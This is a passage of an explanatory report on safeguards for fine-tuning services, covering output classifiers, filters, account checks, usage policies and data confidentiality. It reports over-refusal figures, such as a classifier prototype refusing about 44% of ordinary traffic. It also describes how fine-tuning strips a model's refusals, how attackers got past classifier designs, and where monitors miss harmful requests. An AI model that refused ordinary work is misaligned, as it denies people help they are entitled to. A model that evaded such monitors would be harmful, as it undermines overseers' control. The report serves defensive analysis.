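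| Design | Can customer training change the verdict on a given text? | Added computing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier | No | Depends on its size |
| Unmodified base model | No | About 100% if it reads everything |
| Tuned model judging itself | Yes | Fairly little, since it has already read the exchange |
| Probe on the tuned model | Yes, through the activations | Almost none |

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

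Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, but explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is not. A language model turned the list into training examples, which the researchers used to train one classifier for prompts and another for answers.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and estimates that 183 took an active part. It offered them up to $15,000 to obtain answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have used it commercially.

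An improved version, built to block information about chemical weapons, was much more practical. The researchers tested it on 5,681 automated attacks that used techniques absent from its training data:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacks blocked without classifiers | 14% |
| Attacks blocked with classifiers | 95% |
| Added refusals in 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points |
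| Added computing | 23.7% |

The average hides some of the cost to honest users, because refusals increased more noticeably for chemistry questions.

In another of their comparisons, on a sample of prompts from the human attackers, a model without refusal training gave harmful answers about 16% of the time, compared with 14% for a model with it. Adding the prompt classifier to the model with refusal training cut the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The classifiers evidently prevented far more harmful answers than refusal training did, which suggests that a tuned model could lose its refusals and still be fairly well protected in this subject. But the attackers had written their prompts to get past refusals, so the comparison understates how much refusals help against ordinary harmful requests. It also doesn't include classifiers around the model without refusal training,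 which is the case closest to a tuned model that has lost its refusals.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the prompt classifier with one that also reads the answer as the model writes it. They then reduced the compute required by running a lightweight check on all traffic and a better one only on suspicious exchanges. A false alarm from the lightweight check leads to further review instead of a block, so the provider can make that check very sensitive. In the final system, a probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The system then averages the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's.

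The table compares this system with earlier designs. A high-risk failure is an attack that gets answers in substantial detail to more than five of eight weapons questions. Computing use is relative to that of the older pair of classifiers, not to the protected model's.

| Design | High-risk failures per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused | Relative computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
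| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

If the 23.7% overhead reported in 2025 is a fair baseline, the final system adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model. Its refusal rate is far below the 0.38 percentage points reported in 2025, but the new design can't explain most of that drop, because the older design already refused only 0.073% of traffic in this comparison.

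The improvement in robustness is less certain. Attackers found one high-risk failure in about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours. At the failure rate of the design that runs a small classifier and then a larger one, they would have found about 1.7 such failures, so the improvement over that design could easily be due to chance. Experts outside the reward program also defeated that design, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

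A fine-tuning provider should be careful about copying the cheapest design, because its probe reads the protected model's own activations and the customer's training may have disturbed that check. An exchange that the probe clears never reaches the separate classifier, so about 94% of a tuned model's traffic could depend on the probe. The design with a small and a larger classifier keeps every check outside the tuned model. By the same rough estimate, it would add about 7% to the cost of running the model.

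### How much of this carries over to tuned models

Both Anthropic papers tested Anthropic's own models without customer training. However, Cunningham and colleagues argue that the system's robustness depends more on the classifiers than on the protected model. If so, results for a fully separate classifier should carry over reasonably well to tuned models.

In a study of untuned models, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) points out that a classifier adds nothing when the model would have refused anyway. The study tested seven monitors, each set to a 1% false-positive rate, on several wordings of each of 647 harmful requests. Every monitor was worse at detecting requests that the model answered than requests it refused. In the set of wordings that the model answered most often, the four text classifiers' detection rates were between 1.1 and 6.4 times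 as high on refused requests as on answered ones.

This is bad news for the provider of a base model, since the classifier is weakest on the harmful requests that the model answers. The result is more encouraging for a tuned model. When training removes refusals, the newly dangerous requests are the ones the base model used to refuse, and classifiers detect those best. The four text classifiers flagged between 76% and 99% of requests with the most openly harmful wordings. A classifier that looks redundant around the base model could therefore become very useful once a customer has tuned the model. Karne didn't test this, and the requests that even the base model answers would remain a problem.

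Adding more classifiers may not solve that problem. Karne tested pairs of monitors that blocked a request when either one flagged it. No pair beat the best single monitor at the same overall false-positive rate, because the monitors tended to miss the same requests. Better training data helped more. It raised one classifier's detection rate from 24% to 89% on requests that the model answers, and the improvement carried over to other test collections.

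*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* provides direct evidence on tuned models. Besides the encoded tests described earlier, Youstra and colleagues ran their monitors on Llama models tuned on seven kinds of honest data. The table shows how often each monitor correctly separated ordinary prompts from plainly harmful ones.

| Monitor | General chat data (LIMA) | Six other datasets |
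|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 78.6% | 65.9–99.8% |
| Claude Sonnet with instructions | 83.0% | 97.6–99.7% |
| Tuned model judging itself | 86.0% | 99.1–99.9% |
| Probe trained on many tuned models | 100% | 99.6–100% |

Customers could not change the moderation tool at all, but it still did worst on six of the seven. Protecting a classifier from customer training is only useful if the classifier is accurate. The probe's results also show that an internal check can keep working after honest tuning if it was trained on many tuned models, although nobody in this study tried to train a model to defeat it. The tests focused on prompts, so they provide little evidence about how well a classifier catches harmful answers to innocent questions.

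### What Microsoft and OpenAI apply to live requests

Microsoft runs each prompt and answer through a group of classification models that work alongside the language model. Microsoft says its default policy applies to every Azure OpenAI model except the Whisper speech models, with no exception for fine-tuned models. The policy blocks prompts and answers that reach medium severity in any of the four harm categories Microsoft also looks for in training data. It also checks prompts for attempts to override the model's safeguards, and answers for protected text and code. When the filter blocks something, the customer's software receives an error or a marker that names the category.

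Microsoft stores the filter settings as a policy that the customer attaches to a deployment, the running copy of a model that the customer sends requests to, so a training job can't alter them. The insurer could run the same tuned model in two deployments, with a strict filter for the public and a looser one for its fraud investigators.

Microsoft trained and tested the classifiers for the four main harms in eight languages, including English, Chinese and Spanish, and warns that quality may vary in others. This could matter a lot when a customer tunes a model for a language the base model handles badly. Kashmiri isn't among the eight languages, and the Kashmiri model in Egler and colleagues' tests occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests.

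OpenAI gives less detail. Its *Safety best practices* refers to safety classifiers, cybersecurity checks and misalignment monitoring that the company runs itself, but doesn't explain how they treat tuned models. It separately encourages developers to use the free moderation tool, and they can now request moderation scores together with an answer. This helps the insurer, which wants its chatbot to avoid harmful answers, but offers no protection against a customer who wants them, because that customer can ignore the scores.

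### When customers relax the filters

Every Azure customer can change the severity thresholds. According to Microsoft, the least strict setting open to all blocks only high-severity content. Microsoft's definitions place some instructions for violence against a person at medium severity, so the filter might no longer block them. The base model's refusals would probably stop most such answers, but a customer who tunes the model may have weakened both the refusals and the filter without meaning to weaken either much. A provider could prevent this combination by keeping the medium threshold for any tuned model that refuses noticeably less than its base model.

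Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter off, and only those managed by its account teams or enrolled in an eligible program can apply. An approved customer can remove a filter completely or choose "annotate only", where the classifiers still label each exchange but block nothing. For other models in Microsoft's catalog that run on serverless endpoints, customers can turn filtering off themselves.

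An "annotate only" exemption, in which the filter labels answers without blocking them, is usually better than removing the filter because it keeps a record of the labels. A hospital could let its toxicologists see every answer and send the labeled ones to a supervisor.

Microsoft can still monitor for abuse when the filters are off, but approved customers can apply to modify that monitoring too. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate if no person reviews suspicious cases. A customer with both exemptions depends mainly on the tuned model's own refusals and on the test the model passed before deployment. The exemptions don't change that test's thresholds.

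The approval rules don't describe a separate decision for each tuned model, though the risk can change with every training job. Microsoft already recognizes that filter settings should depend on the model. It warns that GPT-5.4 is more likely than its predecessors to produce explicit content, or harmful content in summaries, and advises customers to evaluate their filters before launch. The same reasoning applies to tuned models, so an exemption granted for the base model should extend to a tuned version only after the provider has compared how the two behave without filters.

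### Harms outside the chosen categories

A classifier looks for the harms its developer chose. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that fixed categories and limited training data leave coverage incomplete, especially for subtle harm, implicit bias and less common languages. Anthropic's published tests concern weapons that could kill large numbers of people. If a claimant asked the insurer's chatbot to help exaggerate a burglary, the request would fall outside what those tests cover, and probably outside Microsoft's four harm categories too.

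The provider can add categories without retraining any customer's model. Sharma and colleagues moved from weapons in general to chemical weapons by writing a new constitution and training new classifiers from it. A base model acting as judge could apply a new rule immediately. But a new category wouldn't help with the biased loan model, because its bias shows only across many decisions.

### Misuse spread across many requests

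Anthropic's newer classifier reads an answer in the context of the conversation, but someone could ask for parts of a harmful project in separate conversations on different days, with no request serious enough to block. OpenAI asks developers to attach a safety identifier to each request, a code that stands for one end user without revealing the person's name. OpenAI can then connect requests and trace misuse to one person instead of to a whole company. The identifiers are optional, so they work best with customers who want to cooperate.

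Combining weak evidence can help a lot. Suppose a classifier detects only 10% of one user's disguised harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones. If the user makes 50 harmful requests, the chance of at least three flags is

1 − Σₖ₌₀² C(50, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁵⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.89

An honest user who sends 1,000 harmless requests would have only about a 1.4% chance of reaching three flags. The provider could therefore review users after three flags and find most of the misuse that individual checks miss.

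False flags tend to cluster, as they do with training files, so a few specialists such as toxicologists could make up most of the honest users under review. A person should read the exchanges before the provider restricts anyone.

### The same words in a hospital

A poison-control doctor and a would-be poisoner can both ask what dose of a drug is fatal. If the prompts and answers are identical, the classifier gives them the same score, so no threshold can allow one and block the other. Microsoft's definitions treat many terms as safe in medical or scientific use, which helps when the text includes that context, but a doctor's short question may not include it.

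The provider could give the classifier a description of the customer's purpose, so that the score becomes c_out(x, y, purpose), or it could relax one category for one deployment. The provider has to verify the purpose itself, because any customer could claim to be a hospital in its own system prompt.

Customers can't count on such an exemption. In *Azure OpenAI API content filtering problems*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, a customer complained of a false positive and asked Microsoft to lift the filter because sensitive discussions were an expected part of its work. Another user replied in May 2026 that Microsoft had rejected their application for modified filters.

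## Account checks, usage policies and enforcement

A provider that can't judge a fine-tuning job from its training data can check who submitted it and what that customer has done before. A file of unusual strings is more likely to be legitimate coming from a drug company that has tuned chemistry models for two years than from an account opened that morning.

The earlier example of 10,000 jobs shows how much this can help. The content filter caught 9 of the 10 malicious jobs and wrongly flagged about 200 honest ones. Suppose 70% of malicious customers use new accounts with no verified business behind them, compared with 10% of honest customers, and the filter is equally accurate for both kinds of account. For a flagged job from a new, unverified account,

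odds of malice = (9 / 200) × (0.70 / 0.10) ≈ 0.32

A flagged job from a new account has about a 24% probability of being malicious, compared with 4% for all flagged jobs and 1.5% for flagged jobs from other accounts. A reviewer who read only the 26 or so flagged jobs from new accounts would find about 6 of the 9 malicious flagged jobs. But three-quarters of those 26 customers would be honest, so a new account justifies a closer look but not a rejection.

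### From open sign-up to invitation

Providers can ask for more or less before they let a customer train a model, and they often combine several of these levels.

| Level of access | What the provider learns | What a hostile customer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Open sign-up | A contact address and a way to pay | Another payment card |
| Payment history | How much the customer has spent, and for how long | Money and time |
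| Verified organization | A person's identity, a company's records, or both | Someone willing to give their name, or forged papers |
| Stated purpose | What the customer says the model is for | A believable story |
| Invitation | Whatever the provider asks before it agrees | The provider's trust |

In 2025, OpenAI's account checks for fine-tuning varied by model. Any paying customer could use supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, but only verified organizations could use reinforcement fine-tuning on o4-mini, a reasoning model, as McKay reported in *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API*. Before that, OpenAI had offered reinforcement fine-tuning only through an alpha program. The company's forum announcement, *Fine-tuning updates*, gives no reason for the stricter check, but when OpenAI first introduced organization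 verification, it said it wanted to reduce unsafe use, according to Singh in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*.

Verification and payment history were little obstacle for one early user. The post *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* recommends the o4-mini service to safety researchers and explains how to get access. Someone on the account had to upload pictures of their ID and face, which OpenAI accepted immediately. The author thought OpenAI might also require a certain usage tier, but a customer could reach tier 5 just by spending $1,000.

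OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes the two kinds of verification the company now has for its products in general. For the business check, OpenAI asks for a legal name, an address and sometimes a tax number, official documents and the intended use. It may compare the answers with public registers and screen the company for risk. The identity check requires a physical government ID and sometimes a selfie, and each person can verify only one account or organization. Some products also require separate approval.

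A customer's verified name is weak evidence of what the customer intends. A registered company can want a harmful model, and an employee can misuse a respectable company's account. Verification mainly helps providers hold customers responsible and avoid readmitting banned customers by mistake.

Customers can easily invent a stated purpose, but the provider can still compare it with the fine-tuning job. If an insurer says it wants a model for claims letters and then uploads thousands of lines about chemistry, a reviewer can ask why the data doesn't match the purpose. Microsoft ties some permissions to the uses approved through its registration form for limited access. For example, customers may use one Azure OpenAI model to write training data for another, but only internal users may do this work, and the tuned model may be used only for purposes permitted under the form.

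OpenAI used to rely more on this kind of advance approval. Until October 2022, developers had to wait for the company to review their applications, according to the change log in its *Usage policies* (2026). About two weeks later, OpenAI also stopped requiring them to register applications and said it would monitor for violations instead. Monitoring scales better, but without registrations the provider has less information to compare a suspicious job with.

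Access to OpenAI's tuning service now depends on whether an organization has used it before. That rule is part of closing the service, so it shouldn't count as a safety check.

### GPT-5 tuning by invitation

Microsoft's reinforcement fine-tuning service for GPT-5 is the clearest current example of restricted access. Microsoft lists it as generally available but "by invitation only", and tells interested customers to contact their account team. Customers can use the same method on o4-mini without an invitation, so the restriction depends on the model.

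Microsoft requires approval for access but doesn't present this as a safety measure. In its May update for developers, Microsoft (2026) said that customers would get stronger compliance guarantees and a service-level agreement, a contractual promise about how reliably the service runs. It didn't say why access requires approval. Limited computing capacity, a shortage of support staff or worry about misuse could each explain the restriction.

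Whatever Microsoft's reason for requiring an invitation, the requirement lets it learn about a customer before the customer trains anything. How much safety this adds depends on the questions Microsoft asks, which neither document describes. The documents also differ on how to get access. The May update tells new customers to request it through the model catalog, which is more open to a small company that has no account team.

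### What the policies forbid and require

A usage policy for fine-tuning matters mainly as grounds for closing an account. It can't stop a training job, and a customer who ignores it can also remove the refusals that help to enforce it. According to the Stanford HAI policy brief, OpenAI has argued that models such as GPT-3.5 aren't high-risk if their providers exclude high-risk uses in their guidelines, periodically look for misuse and take reasonable precautions. Stanford HAI questions this reasoning now that customers can fine-tune the models.

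OpenAI's latest usage policies, which take effect on 20 November 2026, ban "circumventing our safeguards" without mentioning fine-tuning. Someone who deliberately trains away a model's refusals seems clearly in breach. The policies have no specific rule for customers like the company with the high-school chatbot, which weakened its model by accident. The provider would have to infer what the customer intended, and the account's history is often the best evidence.

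Microsoft is more explicit. It says that the prohibited uses in its code of conduct apply to tuned models as well as base models. It also expects customers to:

- remove personal and protected information from their training data
- monitor and audit what the tuned model writes
- give the model's end users clear and accurate information and guidance

For the insurer, this means checking the draft letters after launch instead of relying on the test the model passed beforehand.

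OpenAI adds duties for sensitive fields. A customer can't offer tailored advice that requires a license unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved, and can't automate high-stakes decisions about insurance, credit or medical care without human review. The bank in the earlier example would need a person to review its model's loan decisions. That person would have to see approval rates by district to notice the bias.

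The policies also forbid customers from using OpenAI's models to train substitutes for them, including by writing training data, scoring answers or filtering examples. OpenAI says it bans this because such training can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. The concern is reasonable, but the ban covers only models meant to replace OpenAI's own, so it also protects the company's business.

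OpenAI grants exceptions case by case, based on who the partner is, the proposed use, the safeguards around it and the partner's commitments. Each exception covers only the approved use. Its example is national security work. Independent research on safeguards has no general exemption. The policies allow "model evaluation and benchmarking" within their limits but ban "unsolicited safety testing", without defining the difference. A researcher who repeated the ten-example experiment today without asking OpenAI would probably be breaking the rules.

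### What governments expect

The US standards institute NIST has drafted voluntary guidance called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. In the second draft, from January 2025, NIST recommends that developers assess misuse risk before deploying a model, and collect and respond to information about misuse afterwards. For a developer that offers fine-tuning, a sensible assessment would include models whose refusals a customer has weakened, since testing only the base model would understate the risk.

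The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation. A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 say this generally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. For a given model, the computing needed is roughly proportional to the number of tokens processed, so the condition is approximately

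customer's training tokens > ⅓ × original training tokens

Suppose the original developer trained the insurer's base model on 10 trillion tokens. The insurer then trains it for three epochs on 1,000 letters of 500 tokens each, or 1.5 million tokens in total. Crossing the threshold would take about two million times as much training.

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples would fall even further below that threshold, although ten were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. The amount of computing is a poor guide to how much safety a model has lost. Almost no customer of a hosted service would take on a model provider's duties by crossing the threshold, but a customer can still have duties that depend on how it uses the model. For example, the Act classes assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk, however little training is involved.

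### From a signal to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles suspected violence in ChatGPT. Most of the process could also apply to fine-tuning customers, though the statement isn't about fine-tuning.

The process starts with an automated signal, which OpenAI generates using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files. On a tuning service, the signal could also be a rejected training file, a failed safety test or a run of flagged answers from a deployed model.

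The provider's software can act on some signals immediately. OpenAI and Microsoft already stop jobs with harmful data and block models that fail their tests. If the software makes an error at this point, an honest customer loses one job, which is much less serious than losing an account.

A trained reviewer then looks at the flagged activity, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. The reviewer can find a violation, escalate the case for closer review or dismiss it. For a tuning job, useful context would include the stated purpose, earlier rejections and what the customer did after each one. This would help the reviewer distinguish a customer who deletes the flagged lines from one who resubmits the same material in a new form.

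When OpenAI finds an offense that warrants a ban, it aims to revoke access immediately. That is a sensible response to someone planning an attack, but customers often weaken a model's safety by accident when they fine-tune it, so a provider needs milder responses too. It could first warn the customer, explain the problem and offer to retrain the model with added safety examples. If the customer does nothing, the provider could withdraw the tuned model and leave the rest of the account alone. If one employee at an insurer trained a bad model, closing the insurer's whole account would also shut down every other application it had built on the service.

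When OpenAI fully bans a user, it may also close their other accounts and try to detect new ones. Users can appeal, and OpenAI says it reviews the appeals.

OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people. It also reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. A tuned model's loss of refusals would not by itself lead to either kind of report, though a training file or a later request might.

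The statement doesn't give the number of bans, successful appeals or police reports, so it can't show how often this process catches people who abuse ChatGPT, let alone how well it would work for fine-tuning.

### New, stolen and shared accounts

A banned customer can try again under another name. Suppose the provider has a probability d of closing each account before the customer gets a usable harmful model. If the attempts are independent,

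expected number of accounts = 1 / (1 − d)

When d is 90%, the customer needs ten accounts on average. These cost $50 in total at $5 each, or $10,000 if the provider requires $1,000 of past spending per account before allowing training. Qi and colleagues spent less than $0.20 on training in 2023, so a payment requirement can greatly raise the cost of misuse. The deterrent is somewhat weaker than a $10,000 fee would be, because the customer gets ordinary model use for the money and can learn from each failure.

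Identity checks also make repeat attempts harder. OpenAI limits each person to one verified account, so ten verified accounts would require ten people or ten convincing sets of false papers. OpenAI warns that it may block people who attempt several verifications.

Stolen accounts avoid most of these obstacles because the thief also gets the owner's verified name and clean record, so the accounts a provider trusts most are the most useful to steal. Microsoft's division of roles offers some protection, since a thief with an ordinary user's login could train a model but couldn't deploy it. A provider could also require a new identity check when a long-standing account starts its first tuning job. The check would take an honest customer a few minutes and would stop a thief who has only the password.

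Resellers create a similar gap, because the provider has verified only the reseller and not the companies it passes access to, which may number in the hundreds. OpenAI's new policies require advance approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models. Companies that build a model into their own product don't need this approval, so the insurer could still offer its chatbot to claimants.

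### Who gets shut out

Checks that keep out banned customers also exclude some honest ones. In the forum thread announcing o4-mini tuning, one developer found the service attractive but thought the risk of sharing government ID was slightly too high. The developer hoped OpenAI would eventually open such features to people who don't want to share their ID.

Other customers are willing to verify but can't. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a solo developer reported using a Taiwanese ID card in Chinese with an account in English. The system found a mismatch and locked the verification page, so the developer couldn't try again with a passport. Support staff replied with what looked like standard messages. In *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a customer with a broken phone camera complained that they couldn't use a webcam instead. These are individual complaints,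 so they don't show how often verification fails.

They do show why customers need a way to correct mistakes. According to OpenAI's guide, staff can't override a verification result or explain a decision, and some customers may be unable to retry or appeal. Someone replying in the same camera thread claims that staff can make exceptions in rare cases, but the guide is better evidence of current practice. A person banned for a suspected policy violation can therefore have better appeal rights than one whose ID card the software misread. Offering a manual check after a failed automated one would help small companies most, since they may have nobody else with suitable ID.

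Invitation-only access could shut out independent safety researchers even if they pass every identity check. A researcher who wants to test whether reinforcement fine-tuning weakens GPT-5's refusals needs Microsoft's approval to use the service. OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing has a similar effect. Much of the public evidence about weaknesses in OpenAI's tuning safeguards comes from outsiders such as Qi and Halawi and their colleagues, who found problems for OpenAI to fix.

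A provider could let verified researchers test its safeguards under separate terms. These terms could require researchers to keep the tuned models on the provider's machines, report their findings privately before publishing them, and delete the models afterwards. The provider would still know who was running each job, and wouldn't have to treat it as evidence of an attack when a researcher's model failed a safety test.

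## Customer confidentiality and inspection of training data

Even customers who pass every identity check may not want the provider to read their training data. Companies fine-tune models on medical records, contracts and source code, and many have promised others that they will keep those files confidential. But several safeguards work better when the provider sees and keeps more of the data. A reviewer can't settle a dispute over a flagged line without reading it, and a provider can't detect that two accounts uploaded nearly the same file unless it kept some record of the first.

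Arguments about privacy often run four separate acts together:

- automated scanning, in which software reads the data and produces a score or verdict
- human reading, by the provider's staff or contractors
- retention, which means keeping a copy after the job or request has finished
- use of the data to train the provider's own models

Training on customer data, letting employees read it, scanning it with software and keeping copies are separate practices, so a promise about one doesn't cover the others. A provider could promise never to train its own models on an insurer's claims letters and still let employees read them. It could also scan all the letters without anyone seeing them and without keeping copies.

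### What the current terms allow

The table shows the default terms in OpenAI's data controls guide and in Microsoft's privacy guide for the models it sells directly, along with the safety checks described earlier.

| Company and act | Training files | Tuned model | Later requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: scanning | Before training | Before use | Yes |
| OpenAI: human reading | Possible | No specific rule | To investigate abuse |
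| OpenAI: retention | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes it | Usually up to 30 days |
| OpenAI: own training | Only if the customer opts in | No | Only if the customer opts in |
| Microsoft: scanning | Before training | Before deployment | Yes |
| Microsoft: human reading | No specific rule | No specific rule | After a flag |
| Microsoft: retention | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes it | Stored for possible human review |
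| Microsoft: own training | Only with permission | No, exclusive to the customer | Only with permission |

Maginative's *OpenAI Clarifies its Data Privacy Practices for API Users* reports that authorized OpenAI employees and outside contractors bound by confidentiality may see customers' data when investigating abuse. At least some staff can evidently open training files, because the apparent employee who answered wguo6358 looked up 12 of the customer's photos. The entry on OpenAI's use of tuned models comes from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

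OpenAI's strongest privacy option, Zero Data Retention, lets approved customers keep their prompts and answers out of OpenAI's logs, but it doesn't cover uploaded files or fine-tuning jobs. A law firm could have this protection for every request to its tuned model while the contracts used to train it stayed on OpenAI's servers. The firm can limit how long they stay there by deleting the file after training or setting an expiry date when uploading it.

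When Microsoft deletes an idle deployment, it keeps the tuned model so that the customer can deploy it again. A customer who wants the model removed has to delete it separately.

Amazon promises that data used in reinforcement fine-tuning never leave its governed environment, but the promise doesn't cover whether Amazon scans the data or how long it keeps them. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* introduced 30 days of retention for requests to its most capable models, including on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, where the retained data stay in the host's own cloud. This rule doesn't apply to tuning files or to Claude 3 Haiku, the Claude model that Amazon's customers can tune. A customer of Google or Amazon should ask for a written answer on each of the four acts.

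### Microsoft's private evaluation

Microsoft runs its safety evaluation in a private workspace dedicated to each customer, in the same geography as the customer's Azure resource. It stores no training data for the evaluation and keeps only the pass-or-fail result.

The verdict contains very little information. If 98% of tuned models pass, the average information in one verdict is

−0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.14 bits

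Someone who stole the whole evaluation log would learn almost nothing about the insurer's letters. The private workspace also keeps each customer's evaluation separate.

These protections have two limits. The uploaded file stays in the customer's Azure storage until the customer deletes it, because Microsoft's promise covers only extra copies made for the evaluation. The promise about geography also doesn't cover every later request. If the insurer picks a "Global" deployment, Microsoft may process its prompts in any region where the model runs, though stored data stay in the chosen geography.

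Keeping only the verdict also makes some investigations impossible. If a tuned model passes narrowly and someone misuses it three months later, Microsoft would have no record of which test answers were harmful. It could rerun the test if the model still exists, but a customer with something to hide would probably have deleted it. An honest customer who disputes a failure would also have no stored answers for a reviewer to check.

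Microsoft also cannot link accounts by the content of their training files. If it rejects a model and the same person submits similar data from another account, the evaluation log contains two identical verdicts and nothing that connects them. Microsoft could still link the accounts through payment details or a shared address.

### The case for secrecy and the case for inspection

Many customers assume that a hosted model treats their data as ordinary cloud storage does. eDiscovery Today's *Microsoft Employees Might Review* (2024) reports that Casey Flaherty stopped assuming this after reading in Microsoft's fine print that employees might review prompts and answers. Microsoft has since made AI systems the default reviewers, with people reviewing only when necessary. But even one careful outside reader can be a problem for a law firm. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards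 with our customers* reports that regulated companies said any human reviewer has to be one of their own employees, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports.

Stored data are also at risk of theft and court demands, whatever the provider's intentions. In the *New York Times* copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect Zero Data Retention customers, because it had never kept their data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* describes the order and reports that many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5 under Anthropic's retention rule. The ARC Prize Foundation refused to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions.

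The provider's first argument for inspecting training data is that people harmed by a tuned model never agreed to the customer's confidentiality terms, and the provider runs that model on its own machines. Anthropic argues that a provider can't detect misuse spread over many sessions and accounts if it discards each exchange after scanning it. The same argument applies to training files, since a hostile customer can try again from a new account.

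Inspection can also protect customers. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen company credentials, whose use is hard to detect without monitoring for abnormal behavior. A thief who fine-tunes a model through a customer's account would benefit from that customer's privacy settings.

Both arguments are hard to dismiss, and Anthropic has acted on each. After introducing the 30-day rule, it said eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention until a replacement system was ready. For those customers, it is temporarily going without records it had described as necessary for effective detection.

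### Keeping scores or fingerprints

A provider can keep the result of a scan and discard the text. OpenAI is introducing such a system for live requests, called Private Safety Processing. The customer's content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that the customer controls. Software looks for patterns across related requests, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of any alert, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The customer sees the full alert and can share the content to appeal.

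OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August 2026 and planned to start a wider rollout in September. Its data-controls guide now describes the option but excludes fine-tuning jobs from it. The design would suit fine-tuning jobs fairly well, because a provider could keep each file's scores by category and compare them across jobs.

Even a bare alert reveals something about the customer. For example, a run of self-harm alerts from a law firm's account might hint at the subject of a case. The bigger weakness is that nobody at the provider can check whether the alert was right. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia calls the architecture entirely feasible but hard to verify, and points out that its output isn't a forensic record.

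Scores can't show that two files are nearly the same, but fingerprints can. A hash function turns a line of text into a number that can't practically be turned back into the line. One standard method, MinHash, applies 128 different hash functions to every line of a file and keeps only the smallest result from each. For any one function, the chance that files A and B have the same smallest result equals their overlap:

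P(match) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two files of 1,000 lines share 900 lines, their overlap is 900/1,100, or about 0.82, and roughly 105 of the 128 numbers in their fingerprints should match. Unrelated files would match on almost none. Each fingerprint takes up about one kilobyte.

Matching fingerprints don't prove that anyone meant harm, because two honest customers might both train on the Dolly dataset. A thoroughly rewritten file would get a new fingerprint, so the method mostly catches people who resubmit data with few changes.

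Fingerprints can leak predictable text, too. If each line in a hospital's file is a fixed sentence plus a nine-digit patient number, there are only a billion possible lines, and a modern graphics card can hash them all in seconds. Anyone who stole the fingerprint and knew the hash functions could recover up to 128 real lines. Adding a secret key to the hash would stop an outsider from doing this, but not an employee who has the key.

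### Scanning inside protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's operating system can't read. Engineers call this a trusted execution environment. A private scan of training data could work like this:

1. The customer encrypts its file and uploads it.
2. The processor produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the exact program running in the sealed area.
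3. The customer checks the statement and releases the decryption key to that program only.
4. The program decrypts the file, scans it and sends out a verdict.

The provider then learns only what the program is built to send out. It could learn much more if the program wrote flagged lines to a log, so the protection depends on someone reading the code. But a provider may not want customers to study its screening program. An independent auditor could instead inspect the code and publish the identifier that customers should expect in the attestation.

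Running a model inside the sealed area seems to slow it only slightly. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, measured an overhead below 7% for most typical language-model requests. Moving data between the main processor and the graphics chip caused most of the delay, and the largest models hardly slowed at all. Scanning training data with a classifier is a similar workload. The study didn't test training, so it is weaker evidence about the overhead of tuning a model entirely inside the sealed area.

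*EnclaveX* (Schambach, Le and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would protect the whole process on both kinds of chip, partly because customers now have to share their data and fine-tuning code with cloud companies. The system is an academic design, and neither Microsoft's nor OpenAI's terms describe scanning training files this way.

In the 2026 talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that such hardware can offer stronger guarantees than a written policy, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Each update to the filter changes the attestation, so customers have to approve the new version or trust someone to do so for them. A flaw in the processor could also expose every file it scans.

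### Human review after a flag

If human reviewers read only flagged material, most customers' data stay unread. In the earlier example of 10,000 jobs, the filter flagged about 209, so reviewers would see roughly 2% of honest customers' files.

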